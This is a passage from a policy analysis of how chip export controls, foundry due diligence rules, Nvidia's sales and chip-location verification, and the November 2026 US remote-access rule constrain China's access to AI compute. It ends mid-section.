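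The companies had little say in whether the norm would be binding. ASML wanted to sell its machines, and stopped selling a given machine to China when Dutch law required it. The Dutch government alone could have defeated the controls on immersion lithography, because ASML could supply China even if Nikon did not. The Japanese government could have weakened the controls at almost every step, since Japanese companies make lithography, etching, deposition and coating equipment. The US government had the least direct control over lithography, but it wanted the norm and pressed the other two governments to adopt it. So three governments had to agree, although there were more toolmakers than that.

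The US has a way to regulate foreign companies without going through their governments. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims control over goods made abroad with American technology. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended this claim to chipmaking tools that contain an American chip. Exporters must presume that every tool contains one, so the rule covers virtually all of them, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. However, Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* notes that some of the new controls exempted companies from allied countries. The US therefore left its claimed power to overrule allies mostly unused.

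Export controls still leave a large gap in servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still may, even where they could no longer sell the same machine. Lithography machines need spare parts and regular maintenance, so a ban on servicing would affect China's existing stock, including machines that ASML delivered years ago.

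### How Huawei obtained chips from TSMC

The controls on chips failed in a different way. Since 2020 the US had required a licence to make advanced chips for Huawei, and TSMC had stopped taking Huawei's orders. But in October 2024 the research company TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a TSMC die (the bare piece of silicon before packaging) inside. TSMC notified the US government and cut off Sophgo, the Chinese chip designer for which it had made the die.

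Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China calls Sophgo a Huawei front company and dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024. Citing government officials, policy analyst Gregory Allen reported in March 2025 that Huawei had received more than two million dies. The newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk uses a figure of three million. Huawei's later Ascend 910C combines two dies, so two to three million would be enough for 1 to 1.5 million processors, minus any defective ones.

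TSMC had every reason to know its customer's design well, because it manufactured it, but it apparently did not know whom the designer worked for. TSMC's own checks did not expose the scheme. An outside laboratory discovered it by opening a finished product, after Huawei already had the dies.

The US put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more, but in November 2026 ChinaTalk still described the outcome as zero consequences. The maximum civil fine per violation is the greater of about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings. A fine of $1 billion would imply orders of about $500 million. TSMC takes in $1 billion of revenue in less than three days, based on TrendForce's figures for the second quarter of 2026.

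The condition from the previous section implies that such a fine is a weak deterrent. Suppose a foundry knowingly fills a forbidden order worth *V* and keeps half of it as margin. If it has no stake in the customer and no rival to weaken, it refuses only when *p* × 2*V* > 0.5*V*, so the chance of paying the full fine must exceed 25%. That is well above the estimated yearly chance of catching a price-fixing cartel. In the worst cases, the government can also withdraw a company's export privileges, which would hurt a foundry far more than the fine, but it would be reluctant to do this to the foundry that makes Nvidia's processors.

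No public evidence shows that TSMC knew. The fine mainly gives an honest foundry a reason to investigate its customers, and American export law strengthens that reason because the government can penalize most violations without proving intent. ChinaTalk argues that chip controls need a "BNP Paribas moment", after the French bank that paid almost $9 billion in 2014 for breaking US sanctions.

### The presumption that a chip is restricted

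BIS responded to the Sophgo case by reversing the burden of proof. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, covers logic chips made on a process of 16/14 nanometres or below that have more than a certain number of transistors. A foundry must presume that any such chip it makes is an AI chip that needs an export licence. The same presumption applies to companies that package chips.

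According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the rule allowed three exceptions. An "approved" or "authorised" designer could attest that the chip's performance fell below the AI thresholds. The foundry could package the chip outside China and attest that it had too few transistors for a large AI processor, generally fewer than 30 billion. Or an approved packaging company could give the same attestation. In the second and third cases, the attestation came from a company other than the designer.

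BIS lists approved designers by name after a review. A company not on the list can still count as authorised if it is headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, after which applicants may count as authorised for another 180 days.

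By the time of that extension, it was unclear whether the foundry rule still had any force. Its presumption matters only if a restricted chip needs a licence wherever it goes, a requirement introduced by a companion regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the two as working together, with the AI Diffusion Rule targeting rerouting through third countries and the foundry rule targeting access through foundries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A foundry could then argue that it needed no licence to send dies to an unapproved designer in, say, Singapore.

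This gap stayed open for 18 months. At the end of May 2026, BIS issued guidance on exports to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, pointed out that it did not address the foundry problem, according to Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). A July letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), complained that the loophole remained open. Foundries seem to have done more than the law clearly required. The House committee chairman, who was urging BIS to act, said they had generally complied, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. But they were now following their own policy rather than a clear legal duty.

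On 19 November 2026 BIS closed the gap with a wider rule that also covers rented computing and adds licence requirements for five countries. According to the National Law Review (2026), foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to ship an advanced AI chip anywhere if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. Designers can no longer use the two transistor-count routes if they are from China or other countries of concern, or from Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Both the designer's location and the headquarters of its ultimate parent count, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by opening a subsidiary in Taiwan.

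Xiaomi's 3-nanometre phone processor illustrates the change. Xiaomi says the chip has 19 billion transistors, so a foundry could previously have cleared it on that basis. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Xiaomi must now apply for a licence to have such a chip made at TSMC. He said Qualcomm and other American designers could gain sales as a result, but that this was not the purpose.

The rule also affects companies with no connection to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers in countries outside the eligible groups, notably Israel, cannot be authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Within days, TSMC paused several shipments while it checked Chinese and other customers, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*. The Vanguard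 USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC had not confirmed this. 이's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026) reports fears for Samsung's foundry and for Korean packaging companies, which had used the packaging route to process foreign designers' orders quickly.

The rule has to bind Samsung as well as TSMC. Otherwise, a designer rejected by TSMC could go to Samsung, and TSMC would lose the order without preventing the chip from being made. Since the rule applies to both, the designer's main alternative is SMIC, which has neither EUV machines nor much spare capacity. One government's order works better on foundries than it did on toolmakers, probably because both companies depend on American equipment and customers, and their chips go through a check that BIS defines before leaving the factory.

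### Who pays for the equipment controls

The equipment controls divide the allies because the costs fall unevenly. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales in 2026, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That is well below the 2024 peak but still a large business. American toolmakers have lost sales to China too, but a stricter Dutch or Japanese rule would at least stop competitors from keeping customers that the Americans had to abandon.

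Members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) in April 2026. It would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to anywhere in China and create a presumption that BIS will deny licences for tools, spare parts and servicing for five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei. Existing controls apply mainly to individual factories. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports the sponsors' concern that a company can buy equipment for an older factory and later move it to a more advanced one.

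The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. If they did not, the US would apply its own rules to their companies through the foreign direct product rule. This is close to the Montreal Protocol's method of penalizing countries that stay out, except that the Netherlands and Japan already take part to some extent and the US alone sets the terms.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. The Dutch government rejects the bill's extraterritorial reach and holds that each country should decide its own export controls. In November, Dutch members of parliament backed the government, and some called for protective measures at the European level, according to 凤凰网. ASML depends on American parts, including its light source, so it could hardly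 defy Washington today. But if Washington used that leverage repeatedly, European and Japanese companies would have a reason to design their machines without American components.

The bill has passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the Senate has added a companion version to its annual defence bill. In late November 2026 Congress was still negotiating the text. A Senate amendment or a Dutch concession could change it, and the sponsors have already dropped a proposed countrywide ban on one kind of etching tool.

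### Whether controls speed up Chinese substitutes

ASML calls the MATCH Act a bad idea and argues that a blockade would push China to develop its own equipment faster. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is sound within limits, because a Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its output on an unproven local machine. Welch and Schneider, who favour strict controls, partly agree. They compare gradual tightening to removing puzzle pieces one at a time, which lets China replace each piece before losing the next.

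So far, China has been slow to replace the foreign equipment that matters most. In April 2026, three and a half years after the first US controls, Tom's Hardware reported that China had no domestic equivalent of ASML's immersion machines for volume manufacturing. It also reported that nobody had confirmed production use of the best-known Chinese candidate, from the state-backed company SMEE. China had been subsidising its chip industry heavily for years before 2022, so it would probably be trying to replace ASML even without the controls.

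Chinese chip output has grown, though largely with imported tools. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI processors that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C in 2026. Even if Huawei met that target, it would make fewer processors in the two years combined than it could have built from the dies it obtained from TSMC. Some of the 2025 processors may have used those dies. ByteDance's plan to buy Nvidia chips suggests that Chinese demand for foreign hardware remains strong. Chinese companies are further along in memory, where EUV matters less, and CXMT already has a real commercial position.

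The evidence therefore favours the controls for now, and the objection is mostly about the 2030s. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generates EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. If denying exports today leads China to build its own EUV industry, the three governments will lose their hold over Chinese developers for every purpose, including enforcing a safety norm.

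## Chip sales: Nvidia, its resellers and China

Once TSMC has made Nvidia's processors, keeping them out of China depends on where Nvidia and its resellers send them. The norm is again an American export control imposed for national security. Nvidia is close to being the only seller, so by the counting rule its cooperation alone might be enough. But Nvidia has lobbied for years to sell more to China, and it has little reason to find out whether a customer in another country is buying on China's behalf.

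### Chips designed to fit the limits

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence for sales to China of any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia kept the A100's processing power, slowed its links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It turned the faster H100 into the H800 in the same way.

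BIS closed this route in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test. It also set lower thresholds that depend on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A slower chip now needed a licence if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just short of both thresholds.

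| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licences available from December 2025 |

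Nvidia's redesigns for China were all legal. Total processing performance (TPP) does not measure memory, and the H20 has faster memory than the H100, which helps most when a finished model is answering users. The H20 was therefore better at running models than its TPP implied. If a safety norm set a hardware threshold, any seller with a large market just below it would probably redesign its chips to fit.

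### The H20 ban and the H200 decision

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. The administration reversed its decision in July. In August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of Nvidia's H20 sales in China, as Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα* recounts. The same article cites a Financial Times report that China's internet regulator then ordered companies including ByteDance and Alibaba not to buy a different chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

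On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. The chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that on the same day the Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a smuggling network. Prosecutors valued the chips in that case, some of which were H200s, at $160 million or more.

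Nvidia's legal chip sales to China started slowly and soon ended. In August 2026 Nvidia described its revenue from Chinese data centres as near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In the quarter to 25 October it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*. That was about 2% of the $115.8 billion total revenue Nvidia announced for the quarter. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said these shipments had ended, but gave no reason.

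Beijing's reluctance to approve large imports may explain this. According to The Vanguard USA, Reuters had reported that around 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because the Chinese government withheld approval. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales. If an H200 costs $25,000, $2.4 billion pays for fewer than 100,000 chips, while 600,000 would be worth $15 billion. Either Nvidia had not booked most of the stranded chips as sales or the reported number is too high.

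### How chips reach barred buyers

A Chinese buyer can get Nvidia servers through an intermediary in another country, which orders them from a manufacturer or reseller and names itself or a shell company as the final user. When the servers arrive, a freight company sends them on to the buyer. For years, American exporters needed no licence to ship such servers to Malaysia or Singapore, so falsely naming either country as the destination also avoided a government review.

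Invoices don't show where chips end up. Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2025 attribute 18% of revenue to customers billed in Singapore, although less than 2% of its products by value went there. Most of the gap is presumably legitimate, because multinational companies often route purchases through Singapore, but smugglers' orders look much the same.

The largest prosecution concerns the American server maker Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its senior vice presidents and two other people, according to the Associated Press's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). They allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China. The defendants allegedly forged documents and put out dummy equipment for auditors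 to count. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, which says the alleged conduct broke its policies.

*California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes charges against the owner of Earthmade Computer, a company near Los Angeles. One of its orders, worth about $7.6 million, was for 27 servers with H100 chips. The packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur, but a co-conspirator allegedly wrote soon afterwards that all 27 had gone to China. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* describes a smaller case, in which four people allegedly sent hundreds of chips through a front company, Janford Realtor. By November 2026 the government counted 17 defendants in six investigations.

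The sums in the indictments suggest that buyers of diverted servers manage without Nvidia's help, although the company argues that these servers are a bad purchase because it won't service or support them.

Prosecutions cover only detected schemes, so they give a minimum for the whole trade. If each server in the Earthmade order held the usual eight chips, the price was about $35,000 per chip. At that price, the diverted servers in the Super Micro case held roughly 14,500 chips. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It worked largely from press reports and known cases.

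The median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 is higher than the 100,000 chips in xAI's Colossus cluster at the end of that year. But smuggled chips reach many buyers in separate batches, and a frontier training run needs its chips in one place. Smuggling at 2024 levels could probably support many mid-sized projects more easily than one frontier project.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 after its own monitoring found signs of diversion, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American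 agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The joint statement announced no charges, and Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

The dispute is mainly about what happened after the listing. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months afterward. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission. Both accounts may be true, in which case the government shares the blame. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has expressed frustration at how long Commerce took to restrict exports to Megaspeed, according to Associated Press' *Fury in Congress Over Huang's Reinstatement as Lawmakers Move Forward With Hearings* (2026).

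An investigation published in October 2025 alleged that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China, which is roughly 57,000 chips at the Earthmade price. Bloomberg later found servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre reportedly linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped these machines to a Malaysian customer, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. However, IBTimes UK's *'The Exact Tick-Tock'* (2026) reports that investigators in Singapore found too little evidence to establish that the former executive was involved in certain suspected false declarations.

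Nvidia had Megaspeed's order history from the start. As far as the public record shows, it stopped selling directly to Megaspeed only after investigators asked for that history.

### Using response times to locate a chip

Inspectors can count servers on the day they visit, but some may be dummies, and real ones may leave the next day. Location verification allows more frequent checks. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance from the landmark can be at most

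*ct* / 2

where *t* is the time for the round trip and *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a landmark server in Singapore sends it a message and gets a reply 2 milliseconds later. The chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server, and is probably within 200, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre. A reply from a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. Smugglers can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so they can't make a chip look closer than it is. A slow reply proves little, since ordinary network traffic can also cause it.

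The random number stops a smuggler from recording a reply in advance, and the key stops another machine from answering in the chip's place. If someone extracted the key, a computer in Johor could answer for a chip in Shanghai. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighboring warehouses it is in.

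A disconnected chip sends no reply. The method also does not identify who is using the chip, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting the Johor chip over the internet.

### What Congress wants and what Nvidia offers

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The draft would require sellers to track advanced chips abroad through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users. On its own, that duty could discourage sellers from checking where their chips go. Tracking is therefore the more important part, and signals from the chip are the hardest of the three options to fake.

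A second bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to chip export rules. It would also block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A year earlier, Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, against the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American customers buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China.

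Nvidia's influence weakened in November 2026, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an undisclosed relationship with Megaspeed's former head. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the bills gained momentum after his admission. Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later at Trump's urging, but in early December congressional leaders agreed to put both bills in the annual defence package. They also agreed to include a softened MATCH Act, which would let toolmakers service restricted machines with US permission. Congress had yet to pass the package.

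On 30 November, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software runs on the customer's servers and sends Nvidia readings, including response times, which Nvidia uses to judge whether the chips are where they should be.

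Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool so far covers just over 100,000 chips. The company's data-centre revenue for a single quarter, $107.6 billion, would buy more than a million chips even at $100,000 each. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia gave no start date for requiring foreign neoclouds to use the tool and disclosed no penalty for ignoring the requirement. The requirement doesn't apply to front companies that aren't neoclouds. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the tool's cryptographic check of a chip's identity works on Blackwell and later chips but not on the previous generation, which includes the H100 and H200 chips involved in several of the prosecutions.

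### Nvidia's case against mandates

Nvidia had opposed built-in controls since at least August 2025. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argues that its chips, which run medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as AI models, should contain no hidden way to disable them. BusinessWorld's *Nvidia reiterates its chips have no backdoors, urges US against location verification* reports the company's argument that such features would be a "gift" to hackers.

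This is a good argument against kill switches but a weaker one against location checks, because answering a landmark doesn't give anyone the power to turn a chip off. For example, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* describes an earlier, opt-in version of Nvidia's software that can't disable chips remotely. It is harder to decide what should happen when a chip stops answering. If it shuts down automatically, the location check becomes a kill switch, but if nothing happens, a smuggler can evade the check by disconnecting the chip. The best compromise is probably to stop further sales to the buyer until inspectors have found the missing chips.

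Nvidia's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, also questioned whether tracking would work, calling the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. Its own tracking requirement followed less than three weeks later, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend.

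Nvidia's commercial argument against a chip-tracking mandate is that foreign customers will lose trust in American chips and buy from rivals. There is some evidence that trust would suffer, since Chinese officials summoned Nvidia in 2025 over a proposal to track chips. But AMD and other American sellers would face the same mandate, and Huawei's planned output is too small to replace Nvidia soon. The Chinese government also discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips when no tracking mandate existed, so a mandate can't be the main reason Nvidia is losing that market.

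### Whether every control point fails

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented", an objection that would apply even if Nvidia did everything Congress wanted. It gives three reasons: high demand makes smuggling profitable, better algorithms reduce the need for advanced chips, and the value of AI increasingly depends on how widely people use it, not only on who has the best model.

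The smuggling cases support the first reason, but "any" is too strong. No EUV machine is publicly known to have reached China since the Dutch government stopped exports. These machines are the size of a bus and depend on their maker for servicing, whereas a server fits on a pallet. Under the counting rule, a norm can also hold despite some leakage.

On algorithms, Chatham House cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed to fit the 2022 limits. Its success is therefore as much evidence that the threshold was badly drawn as that chip controls are weak.

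Better algorithms weaken a safety norm more than they weaken an export ban. An export ban aims to keep Chinese developers behind American ones, and a developer with more chips can use the same algorithms to stay ahead. A safety norm might aim to stop anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous capability. As algorithms improve, that capability takes fewer chips, so more providers have to refuse. The third reason matters little for either kind of norm, because wide use of AI in an economy doesn't help a developer obtain chips for a forbidden training run.

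Chatham House recommends combining compute thresholds, limits on who can run advanced models, and identity checks by cloud companies. These measures are sensible, but some depend on others. A developer that cannot buy chips can rent them, so chip controls only work if cloud companies check their customers' identities. Limits on who can run models add another obstacle, at least until someone publishes the weights.

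### A pivotal seller with reason not to look

Refusing a suspicious customer should cost Nvidia little when chips are scarce, because another buyer is waiting. The Vanguard USA reported that the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 export rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, but that Kress said total revenue would not be affected because of the order backlog. The lost margin in the joining condition would then be close to zero, so even a small expected penalty should make Nvidia refuse the sale.

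Yet smuggling flourished in 2024, when chips were also scarce. One reason is that the condition assumes the seller knows which orders break the norm. Nvidia often doesn't, and finding out can be expensive. Suppose a thorough review of its customers would cost $200 million and uncover past violations carrying $1 billion in fines. If Nvidia doesn't review its customers, the government has a 10% chance of discovering the violations anyway. The review would therefore cost Nvidia $1.2 billion, compared with an expected $100 million for skipping it.

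BIS reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. If that halved the fine, investigating would still cost the seller $700 million, so it would save money only if the government had a more than 70% chance of discovering the violations. Mandatory tracking changes this calculation because it reveals diversion whether or not the seller looks for it. Resellers have even less reason to ask questions, because an intermediary may pay them more than an honest customer would.

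The US government has had mixed motives too, because it set the norm but also earned money by relaxing it. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of H200 sales would bring it about $600 million in one quarter.

By refusing to sell, Nvidia can stop a developer from openly ordering 100,000 new chips, but it can't control the chips it has already sold. Any server maker, distributor or cloud company that holds them can still supply the developer, and a seller with a reason not to look will seldom find out which one did. Enforcing the norm therefore requires both Nvidia's participation and someone with no stake in the sale to check where the chips are.

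## Rented computing: the US remote-access rule of November 2026

A company that cannot buy advanced chips can rent them from a data centre in another country. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. The US government began to limit this practice on 19 November 2026, when it started requiring data centres outside the United States to get a licence to rent more than a small amount of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The rule still enforces the export ban, which was imposed for national security, but it gives cloud companies duties that researchers had proposed in 2024 for regulating AI more generally.

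### Four roles for a cloud company

Lennart Heim and seven colleagues made that proposal in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which argues that cloud companies should take on four roles. As securers, they would protect their customers' models and their own infrastructure from theft. As record keepers, they would record who their largest customers are and how much compute each uses. As verifiers, they would check what customers say about their work. As enforcers, they would cut off customers who break the rules.

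Heim and colleagues think providers could do much of this with information they already hold. From billing and performance data, a provider can tell how much compute a job has used, and often whether the job is training a model or running a finished one. A training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, whereas demand from a chatbot's users rises and falls during the day. The provider doesn't have to read the customer's data to learn this. But it can't tell from these measurements what a model can do, so it could enforce a limit on compute much more easily than a ban on a dangerous capability.

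The US government started with record keeping. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The rule would have carried out a 2021 presidential order on cyberattacks and a 2023 order on AI. Commerce took comments until the end of April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025.

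The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 addressed the problem by controlling hardware. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the rule's worldwide licence requirement had exceptions for close allies and small orders. Approved operators could build data centres abroad without a licence for each shipment, but some of them had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. This would have limited the number of chips available to rent elsewhere. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

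Congress has considered a third approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over access to chips through cloud services. By late November 2026, the House had passed it but the Senate had not. BIS had asked Congress for this law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and then issued its own rule without waiting for it.

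### Who needs a licence

The new rule is an "interim final rule", which means it took effect before BIS had collected public comments. In its announcement, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. WilmerHale takes this unusual credit as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

The rule applies to anyone who sends advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States. The sender needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places, so ByteDance cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

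The duty continues after delivery. If a data-centre operator buys chips to serve Indonesian banks and later rents them to Chinese companies instead, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence. Sellers must warn buyers about this when they ship the chips. WilmerHale notes that the rule covers operators that had no part in importing the chips, and makes no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies.

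"Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability. To show that it lacked knowledge, a seller must obtain details of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

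This gives Nvidia and its resellers less reason not to look, because a seller's ignorance can now count against it. But a seller still relies on what the data centre tells it. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly forged documents and showed auditors dummy servers, and a data centre could just as easily supply a false customer list.

According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers customers from any country if they use the data centre to train models for a Chinese company or to provide models to one. Read literally, this could apply to a European developer that rents chips in Norway and sells access to its model to a bank in Shanghai. Earlier chip controls did not restrict that kind of access.

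The rule exempts one kind of work. A data centre can rent any amount of computing to a Chinese company for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content, as long as someone reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must do nothing else and can't generate new content. This exemption presumably helps companies like ByteDance, whose video apps depend on recommendations.

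The exemption is hard to police because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model. The provider therefore has to act as what Heim and colleagues call a verifier. Checking whether a customer is training or running a model won't help the provider much, because recommender systems need training too.

### Five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told ChinaTalk that the four Asian countries were among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. He thinks BIS added Brazil because companies are building large data centres there for ByteDance and others. (Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, but other law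 firms' summaries give only the five.)

Recipients with American parent companies are exempt from this part if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. According to the National Law Review, the report must list the parties, their ultimate parents, any further users, and the quantity and TPP of the chips. So Amazon could equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, but would still need one to rent ByteDance more than the permitted amount of computing there.

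McGuire expects smugglers to move to countries that are not on the list, such as Nepal or Bhutan. BIS can partly counter this by adding countries to the list. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS may also impose import restrictions or tighter export controls on countries that tolerate evasion. BIS probably needs a threat like this, since it can't send inspectors into a Malaysian data centre without Malaysia's agreement.

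### What 12 million TPP amounts to

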